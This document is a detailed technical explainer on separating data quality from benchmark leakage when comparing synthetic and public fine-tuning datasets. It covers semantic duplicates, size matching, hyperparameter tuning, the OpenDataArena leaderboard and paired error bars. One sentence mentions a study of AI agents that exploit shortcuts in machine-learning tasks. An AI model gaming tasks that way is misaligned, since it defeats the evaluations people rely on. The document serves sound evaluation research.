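# Synthetic versus public instruction data in supervised fine-tuning: separating data quality from benchmark leakage

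## Instruction datasets, benchmarks and what a score gain can consist of

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on example instructions paired with the responses it should give. It starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text but has had little or no training in following requests. To compare two collections of fine-tuning examples, developers usually train a copy of the same base model on each and score both copies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Sometimes the copy trained on machine-written examples scores higher than the copy trained on a public dataset. It may have learned more from its examples, but those examples may also have resembled the test questions.

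A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi et al., 2022) measured how much fine-tuning changes this. It tested GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on 119 kinds of task and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much an answer shares the words of a reference answer in the same order. GPT-3 scored 6.8. Its output was mostly irrelevant or repetitive, and it failed to stop at the right point. After fine-tuning on instructions and responses it had generated itself, it scored 39.9. GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned many new facts from its own output, so most of the 33-point gain probably came from learning what a response to an instruction looks like.

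The MMLU benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on world knowledge. GSM8K consists of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks, scored by running the model's code on test cases. The questions in each benchmark are a small sample of the possible questions of that kind. A score supports a conclusion about the rest only if the model has not trained on the test questions.

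### How people build public instruction datasets

Existing research data is the cheapest source of instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates by hand for each of 62 public text datasets to train FLAN, the model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. A template turns a raw pair from a dataset into an instruction and a response. For example, the pair "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." becomes an instruction to translate the English sentence into French, with the French sentence as the response. Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task, so a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative also yields requests to write a review.

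*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition, with correct and incorrect examples. In one task, about analogies between actions and tools, the input is "eat: fork. cook:?" and the answer is "pan". Many of the tasks come from datasets that researchers also use as benchmarks, such as RTE, COPA and WinoGrande, so a public set can openly bring benchmark material into training. To avoid this, Wang, Mishra and colleagues dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with one of their test tasks, which left 757 training tasks in English. This precaution covers only their own test split and does not protect the WinoGrande score of a team that trains on the whole collection.

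Other public sets contain new writing. Databricks, a data and AI company, had thousands of its employees write more than 15,000 prompts and responses for the Dolly dataset. Databricks told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia, which was allowed for some categories. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 15,014 records, with fields for an instruction, a context, a response and a category. In a "closed QA" record, for example, the context might be a paragraph about an airline, the instruction a question about when it began flying, and the response a date.

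According to Ma, Li and Shang (2024) in *Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets*, 13,500 volunteers around the world created OpenAssistant Conversations. The dataset consists of dialogues in which one volunteer might ask why bread rises and another would reply as the assistant. It also records which replies people preferred.

### How models write synthetic ones

Synthetic instruction data are training examples whose instructions, responses or both come from a language model. Self-Instruct starts from 175 tasks written by researchers. At each step the program shows the model eight instructions, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and prompts it for more. The model then writes an input and a response for each new instruction. For classification tasks it picks the label first and then writes an input to fit, because otherwise it tends to produce inputs that share one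 label. For example, when the task is to detect grammatical errors, it mostly writes correct sentences. A filter discards any instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing one is 0.7 or higher. Wang, Kordi and colleagues ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances. The filter compares new instructions only with earlier ones in the pool, so checking them against a benchmark is a separate, optional step.

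Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, reused the 175 seed tasks with a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher, meaning the model that writes the synthetic instructions or responses. They generated 52,000 examples for less than $500 and used them to fine-tune Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B. The change of teacher matters because GPT-3 had generated its own training data in Self-Instruct, whereas LLaMA learned from a model that could do things it could not.

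Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite existing instructions, usually to make them harder or more specific. "Sort a list of numbers" might become "Sort a list of dates that use three different formats, without importing a library". Magpie needs no existing instructions. It gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generates a plausible request, such as "How do I keep basil alive indoors?", and then answers it.

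Distilled reasoning traces are the steps a teacher model generates while working toward an answer, collected to train another model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reason through two-suspect murder mysteries, then fine-tuned the smaller Olmo 3 on the mysteries and the reasoning.

### Three questions inside "synthetic versus public"

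The usual contrast runs together who wrote the instruction, who wrote the response, and whether anyone outside the team can obtain the data. These vary independently. Ma and colleagues sort public sets by the authors of the two halves, and adding the matter of release gives a grid like this one:

| Data | Instructions by | Responses by | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | people | people | yes |
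| InstructGPT's fine-tuning data | people | people | no |
| ShareGPT90K | people | a model | yes |
| Alpaca | a model | a model | yes |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on data from its users and about 40 hired annotators. ShareGPT90K consists of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to post. Alpaca is both synthetic and public. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) combined human-written responses with model-written instructions. They used web documents as the responses and had a model write an instruction that each document could answer.

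A headline such as "synthetic data beat public data" therefore doesn't identify the cause of the gain. If the synthetic set pairs human-written instructions with a strong teacher model's responses, the gain may come from the teacher. If a model also wrote the instructions, they may have drifted towards the phrasing and subject matter of well-known tests, which were probably in the teacher's training data. Anyone can search a released set for test questions, but the set may also have entered the training text of later base models. Teams usually have in mind a comparison between a machine-written collection and a released one whose instructions people wrote or converted from existing tasks. Each condition in such a comparison is called an arm, so the two models are the synthetic arm and the public arm.

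### Four parts of a score gain

Let Δ be the synthetic arm's score minus the public arm's. As a matter of bookkeeping,

Δ = S + E + F + C,

where S is skill that carries over to other tests, E is exposure to the test items, F is familiarity with the benchmark's task and format, and C is chance. Every term is a difference between the two arms and can be negative. If the public arm trained on WinoGrande questions and the benchmark is WinoGrande, E counts against the synthetic arm.

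Data quality in this comparison means S, which is narrower than the common usage, where good data are accurate or well written. One of the Self-Instruct researchers checked 200 of the generated examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. Every part was valid in 54% of the examples. These data are poor by the usual standard, but whether they are poor in the sense of S depends on what a model can do after training on them. Testing this requires questions that the data could not have been built to match. A fresh test has questions that people wrote or first published after the team had fixed the training data and models. A control benchmark tests the same skill, but the training data were not built around it.

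Exposure is the effect of leakage, which is the presence of test items or equivalent material in the training data. Many papers call leakage "contamination". *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists several routes for it, including direct copying, paraphrases that string matching misses, and datasets derived from a benchmark. Developers try to prevent leakage by decontamination, searching the training data for test items and removing the matches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test instances, looking for shared strings, near-duplicates and equivalent meaning. It explains that reusing or closely paraphrasing test items makes it hard to tell a gain in capability from memorization.

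Familiarity is easy to confuse with exposure, and the best evidence that it is a separate thing comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They evaluated 56 base models and fitted the accuracy A of each to

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

In this equation, C is the computation spent on pretraining (above, it stood for chance), c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, r is the score from guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same task-relevant data, which for MMLU was about 100,000 examples from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. After that, the advantage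 was small and statistically insignificant.

That result alone does not rule out leaked MMLU questions, but a further experiment makes leakage an unlikely explanation. The newer models had no visible advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that do not normally present lettered options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recast the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the advantage appeared. Since only the format had changed, practice with the format explains the difference better than memory of the questions does.

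Familiarity with the test can favour either synthetic or public data. In the Self-Instruct experiments, GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on the Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks, almost ten points higher than after training on its own generated data. The test tasks came from the same collection, and Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute the lead to similar instruction style and formatting. Such familiarity helps a user who wants multiple-choice questions answered, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training for the test task as acceptable or at least unavoidable. However, a gain from familiarity does not show that the data taught a broader skill.

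Chance affects scores through the choice of benchmark questions, the random order of training examples, and random sampling when the model generates answers. A team that builds twenty versions of a synthetic dataset and reports the one with the highest score can make this worse, because it has partly selected for luck on those questions. *BAITBENCH* notes that repeated use of the same held-out test can pass information about it to the developers even when no test item enters the training data.

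### One test item and its neighbours

The difference between exposure and ordinary learning is easiest to see in a single question. Item 297 of MBPP is "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." For example, flattening [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, removes elements from the end, and then reverses the result.

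Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, and found another function that does the same job. It comes from Dolmino, part of the pretraining mix. It walks through the list from the front and calls itself whenever it meets an element that is also a list. The wording differs, and so does the method, but a model that has learned to write one can solve the other. Several kinds of training example can stand near item 297 (all but the Dolmino function are invented):

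| Relation to item 297 | Training example |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The item's own sentence, perhaps with different spacing or markup |
| Paraphrase | "Turn a list of lists into one flat list, however deep the nesting goes." |
| Semantic duplicate | The recursive function from Dolmino |
| Benchmark-adjacent data | "Write a function to rotate a given list by k places", with a short solution and test cases |
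| Ordinary practice | Repairing a script that crashes when a file is missing |

An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. Paraphrases are the simplest kind. Benchmark-adjacent data imitate a benchmark's questions without copying any of them, so they add to F rather than E. A synthetic pipeline can produce large amounts of such data, even if no one intends it to.

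A training example counts as a semantic duplicate if its answer contains the answer to the test problem, but not if it solves only part of that problem. For example, MBPP item 431 asks whether two lists share an element, so a training example that asks for all the shared elements is a duplicate. Of 1,200 MBPP pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues classified 19.3% as paraphrases in the same language, 22.6% as training problems that strictly generalize the test item, and 42.9% as the same algorithm under a different problem statement.

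The category's boundary is unclear for looser matches. The Olmo 3 data include a request to add up every integer in a nested list, which the search matched to MBPP item 65. The same request is a borderline duplicate of item 297, because the program must traverse the list in the same way but does something else with the elements. Because the definition concerns tasks, a duplicate can also have a wrong answer. One duplicate of item 82, on the volume of a sphere, is a line of C-style code that computes 4/3 in integer arithmetic, which gives 1, so it returns the wrong volume.

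One could reasonably object to calling any of this leakage, since flattening a list is a textbook exercise and a model that has practised it has learned some programming. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a general form of this objection, that developers may want their training data to cover all common tasks and that this may serve users well. They accept the point but hold that anyone who works this way should acknowledge departing from a strict separation of training and test data. For a comparison of datasets, the important question is how far the benefit extends. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to other tests of the same skill, and training on semantic duplicates produced this kind of gain in some of their experiments. Such a gain involves more than remembering particular answers, but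 it still falls outside S and belongs with familiarity in a broad sense.

### A running example

In a hypothetical comparison on a 1,000-item benchmark, the model fine-tuned on synthetic data answers 660 items correctly (66%) and the model fine-tuned on public data answers 600 (60%).

Suppose that the synthetic set contains semantic duplicates of 100 of the items, and that on those the synthetic arm gets 95 right and the public arm 60. These items account for 3.5 of the six points. On the other 900, the synthetic arm gets 565 right (62.8%) and the public arm 540 (60.0%). The 25 extra answers could reflect a better grasp of the subject, practice with the benchmark's style, or luck. The 35 extra answers on the duplicated items need not all come from leakage either, since a more skilful model would have done better there too. Even with no duplicates, the same 66-to-60 lead could come almost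 entirely from skill or almost entirely from familiarity with the format. Because the scores are the same in all these cases, the team needs other evidence to find out how much of the six-point lead would remain on other questions.

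## Holding data size, training and base model fixed

The team has to rule out causes outside the content of the data before dividing the synthetic arm's six-point lead into skill, exposure, familiarity and chance. The synthetic set may be larger, the team may have trained on it for longer, or the two arms may have started from different base models. A matched comparison gives both arms the same base model, with comparable data size and training. It does not control for leakage, because leaked items are part of the data's content.

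### Four ways to match size

Suppose each arm trains on 10,000 examples. The synthetic responses are reasoning traces that average 2,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), while the public responses average 200. The model learns by predicting each token of each response, so one pass through the data trains it on 20 million tokens in the synthetic arm and 2 million in the public arm, even though the number of examples is the same.

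The team could match tokens instead, by cutting the synthetic set to 1,000 examples or enlarging the public set to 100,000. The public set would then have ten times as many instructions. N examples with an average response length of L contain N × L response tokens, so two sets with different L cannot match on both N and N × L. Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the make-up of the data, as well as its total length, affects how efficiently a model learns from its tokens. Matching tokens therefore leaves a difference in the number and length of examples that can affect the results.

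The team can also give every arm the same number of training steps, where each step updates the model once from a batch of examples, or train each arm on its full dataset.

| What the team matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Examples | Response length, and so the number of tokens the model learns from |
| Response tokens | The number and variety of instructions |
| Training steps | The number of distinct examples, how often each one repeats, and the tokens per step |
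| Full released size | All of the above |

A token-matched run is a useful check on an example-matched one. *DataEvolver* (2026), which presents an automatic pipeline for preparing training data, mostly gave its arms equal numbers of examples. As a control, it also sampled the raw data so that both arms had 1.5 million tokens. The prepared data still scored higher, with 98.4 against 86.5 on the easier part of the ARC science questions and 92.2 against 89.0 on the harder part. Extra tokens therefore do not explain that lead, although this is one pair of runs and the arms may now differ in their number of examples.

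Matching the number of training steps can make a comparison badly misleading when one dataset is much smaller. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the base model Olmo3-7B for 51,200 steps with one example per step. One pass through 51,200 reasoning traces gave an average accuracy of 17% across GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two years of the AIME mathematics competition. Thirty-two passes through 1,600 of the same traces gave 39%. If the larger set had been public and the smaller one synthetic, a step-matched comparison would have credited the synthetic data with a 22-point gain that came from repetition. Much of the gap arose because single-pass models finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, whereas the 32-pass models finished about 89%.

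Training on the full released sets shows which dataset someone should download. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Fixing It in Post* with two large public mixtures, Tulu (0.94 million examples) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million). Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.3 on 14 benchmarks after training on Tulu and 51.4 after SmolTalk. This doesn't show that a typical SmolTalk example is better, because SmolTalk is larger and 70% of its examples are multi-turn conversations, against 5% in Tulu. For further experiments, Djuhera and colleagues drew about 100,000 examples from each set while preserving its mix of material, which removes the difference in size but keeps the difference in conversation structure.

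### Why a curve is better than a point

Any single matched size could favor one arm, so the team should train each arm at several sizes, say 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples. It can plot the scores twice, once against the number of examples and once against the number of response tokens. If the synthetic arm leads throughout both plots, the ranking does not depend on whether the arms are matched by examples or by tokens. If the lines cross, the better arm depends on how much data the user has.

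Performance gaps between datasets change with dataset size. Kopiczko and colleagues had two teacher models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, write solutions to mathematics problems, and trained Olmo3-7B on each collection. With 6,400 training steps, the best average accuracy was 21.6% with the small teacher's solutions and 26.1% with the large teacher's. With 25,600 steps, the figures were 20.8% and 35.5%. The gap grew from under 5 percentage points to almost 15 because extra data from the small teacher stopped helping.

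Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Data Loop*, found that which of two selection methods worked better depended on the size of the training set. One method chose the longest examples from each topic, using length as a stand-in for difficulty, and the other chose examples at random. The long examples gave faster gains at around 100,000 examples, but their benefit levelled off and random selection scaled better, so testing at only one size would have led to a conclusion that fails at the other.

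Small and large sets may need different training settings, which complicates comparisons across data sizes. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, used batches of 32 examples and 13 epochs (passes through the data) for sets of under 1,000 examples, and batches of 512 and 5 epochs for sets of over 31,600. With batches of 512, a set of 1,000 examples would give the model only about two updates per epoch. The settings can therefore vary with data size, as long as both arms use the same settings at each size.

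Leakage can make the benchmark score rise smoothly with the amount of data, just as learning a broader skill would, so a curve of score against data size cannot by itself distinguish the two. If 100 of 10,000 synthetic examples duplicate test items, a random tenth of the set will contain about ten of them, and larger samples will contain more.

### Template, masking and length limits

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. Reasoning models often have further markers around their reasoning. Guha and colleagues replaced the markers in their OpenThinker-7B model with simpler ones. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 31.3 to 32.7, but its score on the LiveCodeBench programming test fell from 41.8 to 33.6. They judged the templates roughly equivalent overall, but a team trying to explain a six-point lead can't ignore an eight-point change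 on one benchmark.

The prompt at test time can matter even more. Guha and colleagues tested Nemotron Nano, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from NVIDIA, on the 2025 AIME. It scored 45.3% with its reasoning mode on and 2.0% with it off. Both arms therefore need the same template in training and the same prompt and answer-length limit in testing.

Loss masking determines which tokens the model learns to predict. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For an instruction x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual version is

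loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which adds up how badly the model predicts each response token given everything before it. The instruction appears only as context. Without the mask, the sum also covers the tokens of x, and this can affect the arms unequally. Dolly's closed questions pair a long paragraph with a short answer, so without a mask most of the training on them would go into predicting the paragraph. Leaked questions would also have a more direct effect, since the model would practise reproducing their wording as well as answering them.

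*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) studies different weights on instruction and response tokens, not just the choice between masking and not masking. Its training sets range from 1,000 to 150,000 examples and differ in prompt and response length. A comparison of two datasets should use the same masking rule for both, or try the alternatives on both.

Length limits are easy to overlook. If the software cuts every example at 4,096 tokens, a short public response is unaffected, but a 10,000-token reasoning trace loses its ending, and the model never learns how such a trace reaches an answer. Many teams also use packing, which joins several examples into one long sequence to save computation. Guha and colleagues concluded that packing did not hurt performance overall, but in their test GPQA accuracy was 46.5% with packing and 34.7% without it, while accuracy on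 the 2024 AIME was slightly lower with packing. It is again safest to treat both arms alike.

### One shared setting or equal tuning

Training both arms with the same learning rate and number of epochs may favor one by accident, even though it seems the fairest arrangement. The learning rate controls how far each step changes the model, and the best value can depend on the data.

*Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) shows that a researcher who tries only one combination of training settings could report either of two datasets as better. The datasets were 1,000 human-curated examples (LIMA) and the 1,000 longest examples from the synthetic Alpaca set. Moon, Seo and Lim chose two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs. They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset under all 16 combinations and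 used GPT-4o to compare the answers. Some combinations favoured the Alpaca examples on all three tests, while others favoured LIMA. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since one of the tests had only 180 prompts.

Both datasets gave their best results with the same settings, which included 15 epochs of training. Most earlier studies that Moon and colleagues surveyed had trained for three. With the best settings, the synthetic examples performed better. Moon and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each dataset and comparing the best results.

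Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, reach the same recommendation from experiments on pretraining. They compared a web text collection with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. A small increase in the learning rate reversed the order of the two, both in prediction loss and in average benchmark accuracy, with three runs per condition. To explain why, they approximate the change in validation loss after a single training step:

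Δℓ ≈ −η (g_val · g_D) + (η²/2) g_Dᵀ H g_D.

Here η is the learning rate, g_D is the direction in which the training data push the model's parameters, g_val is the same for the validation data, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. At a very small η, the first term dominates, and the better dataset is the one whose g_D agrees more closely with g_val. At a larger η, the second term can outweigh this advantage and reverse the datasets' ranking.

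Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore suggest ranking datasets with a very small learning rate. In their tests on 23 pretraining datasets, this made the rankings from a small model correlate at over 0.95 with those from a larger, fully tuned one. The method is less suitable for the question here because such a small learning rate could leave a fine-tuned model without the answer format it needs. The first term also rewards similarity between the training and validation data, so if the validation questions come from the benchmark, a dataset full of test items will rank very well.

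For this comparison, equal tuning effort is better than one shared setting. For example, a team might try three learning rates and three epoch counts for each arm, choose each arm's best combination, and compare the two. The effort has to be equal because an arm with 40 attempts has more chances of a lucky result than an arm with five. The 18 runs in this example also provide nine comparisons at shared settings. If the synthetic arm leads in all nine, the choice of setting cannot explain the lead. A single shared setting still makes sense for someone who cannot change their training process, but the result then measures how well the data suit that process.

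### Choosing the checkpoint

Teams save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and later pick one to report. They should choose the checkpoint, the learning rate and the number of epochs using development questions that are not in the final tests. Otherwise they select a model on the same questions they use to report its score. Both arms need the same development questions, which should come from neither dataset, because questions held back from the synthetic set, for example, would favour checkpoints that had learned its style.

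Guha and colleagues used eight benchmarks to make decisions about their data and held back four others until they had finished, so they could not have selected data to suit those four benchmarks' particular questions. However, two of the four are the next year's AIME and a later portion of LiveCodeBench, so familiarity with the format would carry over.

Kopiczko and colleagues, by contrast, chose each model's learning rate by its benchmark accuracy. They tuned it on the single pass through 51,200 examples, which then scored lower than repeated training, so the tuning probably did not create their main result. Their experiments also give a reason to select checkpoints by accuracy on development questions rather than by loss on held-out text, because validation loss kept rising with more epochs while benchmark accuracy improved. The best number of epochs varied by model. At a fixed number of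 steps, Qwen3-4B reached its highest average accuracy, 29.1%, with 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128, whereas Olmo3-7B stayed near 38% from 16 epochs onward.

### Crossing instructions with responses

A two-by-two design separates the effect of the instructions from the effect of the teacher. The team takes one set of human-written instructions and one set of model-written ones, and has each of two teachers answer both sets. It then trains four models, whose scores are a, b, c and d:

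| | Responses by teacher A | Responses by teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions by people | a | b |
| Instructions by a model | c | d |

The difference c − a isolates the effect of changing the instructions when teacher A writes all the responses, and d − b does so for teacher B. The differences b − a and d − c isolate the effect of changing the teacher. If d − b is much larger than c − a, the value of the synthetic instructions depends on which teacher answers them. With only one teacher, the team can still measure c − a, but it cannot tell whether the result would hold with another.

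A public dataset often has human-written responses too, so the team should include it in its original form as a fifth arm with score h. The headline lead then splits into two parts:

c − h = (a − h) + (c − a).

In the running example, the synthetic arm scores 66 and the original public arm 60. If the public instructions with teacher A's responses score 65, then five of the six points come from replacing the responses and one from replacing the instructions, so "synthetic instructions beat human ones" would describe the result poorly.

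Guha and colleagues varied both the source of the questions and the teacher on a large scale, though they did not test every combination. They collected questions from 62 sources, some written by people and some by models, took 31,600 from each, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer all of them, even those that already had answers. In mathematics, the best model-written source scored 58.8 and the best human-written source 58.5. Later they kept a selected set of mathematics questions and changed the teacher. Training on QwQ-32B's responses gave a mathematics score of 71.6, compared with 64.8 for DeepSeek-R1's. At least between these alternatives, the choice of teacher mattered more than whether people or models wrote the questions.

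Sources with equal example counts could still differ in variety, because Guha and colleagues repeated questions when a source had fewer than 31,600. They also did not match the number of response tokens between sources. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction training, so the scores measure what a dataset adds to that earlier training, not what it would teach a base model.

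Filtering must also be the same in every condition. When Gao and colleagues kept only responses that a checking model had judged correct, the average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 75.0 to 77.0, with 100,000 examples both with and without the filter. If only the synthetic data is filtered this way, part of its lead comes from the filtering.

### OpenDataArena

In *OpenDataArena* (2025), a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory applied the same training process to more than 120 public datasets. The team did over 600 training runs and 10,000 evaluation runs, using three base models (Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B) and 22 benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning. It chose datasets that were popular, recent and of manageable size. Many were synthetic, so the comparisons are as much among synthetic sets as between synthetic and human-written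 ones.

The project's stated principle was to train under identical conditions, but it did not fully follow this. All runs lasted three epochs. On Qwen2.5, however, ordinary datasets had a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a limit of 4,096 tokens and no packing, while datasets of long reasoning traces had a learning rate ten times higher, a limit of 32,768 tokens, and packing. These adjustments are sensible, but when a set of long synthetic traces beats a set of short public answers, the two sets have also been trained with different settings.

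The team then tested whether datasets that worked well on Qwen2.5 also worked well on Qwen3. It ranked the datasets on each model and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Domain | Correlation between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 rankings |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.902 |
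| Science | 0.354 |
| Code | 0.281 |
| General tasks | −0.323 |

Only the mathematics ranking clearly carries over from one base model to another. The correlations are computed across 23 datasets. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.96 for mathematics, while the other three intervals all include zero. Outside mathematics, a comparison on one base model is therefore weak evidence about another, and a synthetic corpus may suit some base models and not others.

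*OpenDataArena* attributes the negative figure for general tasks to saturation, arguing that Qwen3 had already learned what those datasets teach. The training settings could also explain it. The published configuration has two recipes for Qwen2.5 but only the one for long reasoning traces for Qwen3. If that recipe was also used for the short datasets, their learning rate was ten times higher on Qwen3 than on Qwen2.5. The changes in rank fit this explanation. In general tasks, a set of GPT-4o mathematics answers fell from 1st to 20th and a Tulu 3 subset fell from 3rd to 22nd, while a set of long distilled mathematics traces rose from 13th to 2nd. Saturation could produce the same pattern, and only runs with matched settings would distinguish the two explanations.

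The choice of datasets may also have lowered the correlations. The performance analysis covers only the union of the top 50 datasets in each domain, so it tends to exclude datasets that did badly on every model. For example, if one dataset is good on both models, one only on the first, one only on the second, and one on neither, the correlation between the two models' results is zero. Removing the last dataset lowers it to −0.5. Including only top-ranked datasets can also weaken a real positive correlation by narrowing the range of scores.

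The average length of a dataset's responses was the strongest predictor of mathematics scores, with a correlation of 0.81. In code the correlation was −0.29. The team interprets the mathematics result as evidence that models learn more from detailed reasoning than from bare answers, which is plausible. But at an equal number of examples, longer responses also mean more training tokens, and the long traces were trained with a different recipe. They may also tend to come from newer and stronger teachers. An experiment could isolate length by having one teacher answer the same questions both briefly and at length, then comparing the two sets at an equal number of examples and at an equal number of tokens.

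*OpenDataArena* also rates datasets by efficiency, which is the gain over the base model divided by the number of training examples. This ratio is misleading when gains level off, because later examples add little and so lower the average gain per example. Gao and colleagues, who continued the project, built mixtures of 101,000 and 506,000 examples. These raised Qwen2.5's mathematics average from 39.8 to 71.2 and 72.8, respectively. Their efficiencies were 0.311 and 0.065 points per thousand examples, so the smaller mixture rates as almost five times more efficient, although the larger one scored higher.

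The distortion is greatest for tiny datasets. LIMO, a collection of 817 carefully chosen reasoning problems, raised Qwen2.5's overall average by 8.1 points, for an efficiency of 9.920. The larger mixture raised it by 19.6 points, but its efficiency is 0.039. Dividing by a small dataset size also magnifies noise. A one-point fluctuation changes LIMO's efficiency by about 1.2, far more than the entire efficiency of any large set. On Qwen3, LIMO's gain was 0.4 points and its efficiency 0.490. A small file of leaked test questions could score extremely well on this measure. *OpenDataArena* warns that very efficient datasets often have a low ceiling, but the score-against-size curve shows this without a ratio.

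The project's central claim is that when the base model, settings and evaluation are fixed, differences in performance can be "directly attributed to the data itself". Apart from chance, this is right where the settings really are the same. But "the data" includes any test items in the training sets, so fixing the settings doesn't separate skill, exposure and familiarity as causes of a dataset's lead. This is a practical concern because the team traced the datasets' ancestry and found benchmarks among the sources of some training sets.

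Using the same leaderboard to choose data and test it can also inflate scores. Gao and colleagues chose the datasets in their mixtures by their *OpenDataArena* results, then evaluated the mixtures on benchmarks from the same suite. They removed training examples that shared word sequences with the tests, but choosing the top-ranked sources still favours datasets that scored well on those benchmarks by luck or resembled them in style. The larger mixture averaged 65.6 on Qwen2.5, six points above the best earlier dataset. That result would be stronger evidence of skill if the benchmarks had played no part in the choice.

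*OpenDataArena* also doesn't show how much its results depend on chance. It averages eight evaluation runs for the small mathematics competitions, which reduces random variation from generating answers but not from training. Training each of the three base models once on each of the 120 datasets would take 360 runs, so the total of over 600 may include repeats. But the team doesn't report the spread between repeated training runs, so a reader cannot tell whether two neighbouring datasets on the leaderboard would keep their order if the team retrained the models.

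## How large a difference must be to count

The six-point lead in the running example comes from one pair of trained models and one set of 1,000 questions. To find out how much of it could be chance, the team has to measure each source of chance separately. One source is the training seed, the number that fixes the order of examples and other random choices in training.

| Source of chance | How to measure it |
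|---|---|
| Which questions the benchmark contains | Calculate it from how the results vary across questions |
| Which answers a model happens to generate | Have the same trained model answer the same questions again |
| The training seed | Train again on the same examples with a new seed |
| Which examples the team drew from a dataset | Draw other examples and train again |

Retrained models also generate new answers, so the spread in their scores includes noise from answer generation, but not from the choice of questions, because every model is tested on the same ones.

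### Comparing the arms question by question

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between their scores on each question.

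Suppose that the synthetic arm alone is right on 140 items and the public arm alone on 80. Both are right on 520 and both wrong on 260. Each item scores +1, −1 or 0, depending on which arm did better, and the standard error of the average is

√(220 − 60²/1000) / 1000 = 1.47 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the lead is therefore 3.1 to 8.9 points. With only the two totals, one would have to use the unpaired formula, √(0.66 × 0.34/1000 + 0.60 × 0.40/1000), which gives a standard error of 2.16 points and an interval of 1.8 to 10.2. Pairing narrows the interval because the two arms tend to answer the same questions correctly.

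Many papers publish only total scores, so readers have to estimate the paired standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. The synthetic arm's own standard error is 1.50 points, which is close to the paired standard error here.

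A lead too large to be chance can still come from leakage. On the 900 items without semantic duplicates in the synthetic data, the lead is 2.8 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so the interval runs from just below zero to 5.7. Chance could plausibly explain the lead on those items, but not the lead on the whole benchmark.

### Sampling more answers

Part of the 1.47 points comes from randomness in generating answers. With n questions and K answers per question from each arm, Miller's formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) is

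(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n.

Here ω² measures how much the arms' true difference in accuracy varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each arm's answers vary on a fixed question. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the σ terms. If those terms make up half of the variance in the running example, eight answers per question would cut the standard error from 1.47 to 1.10.

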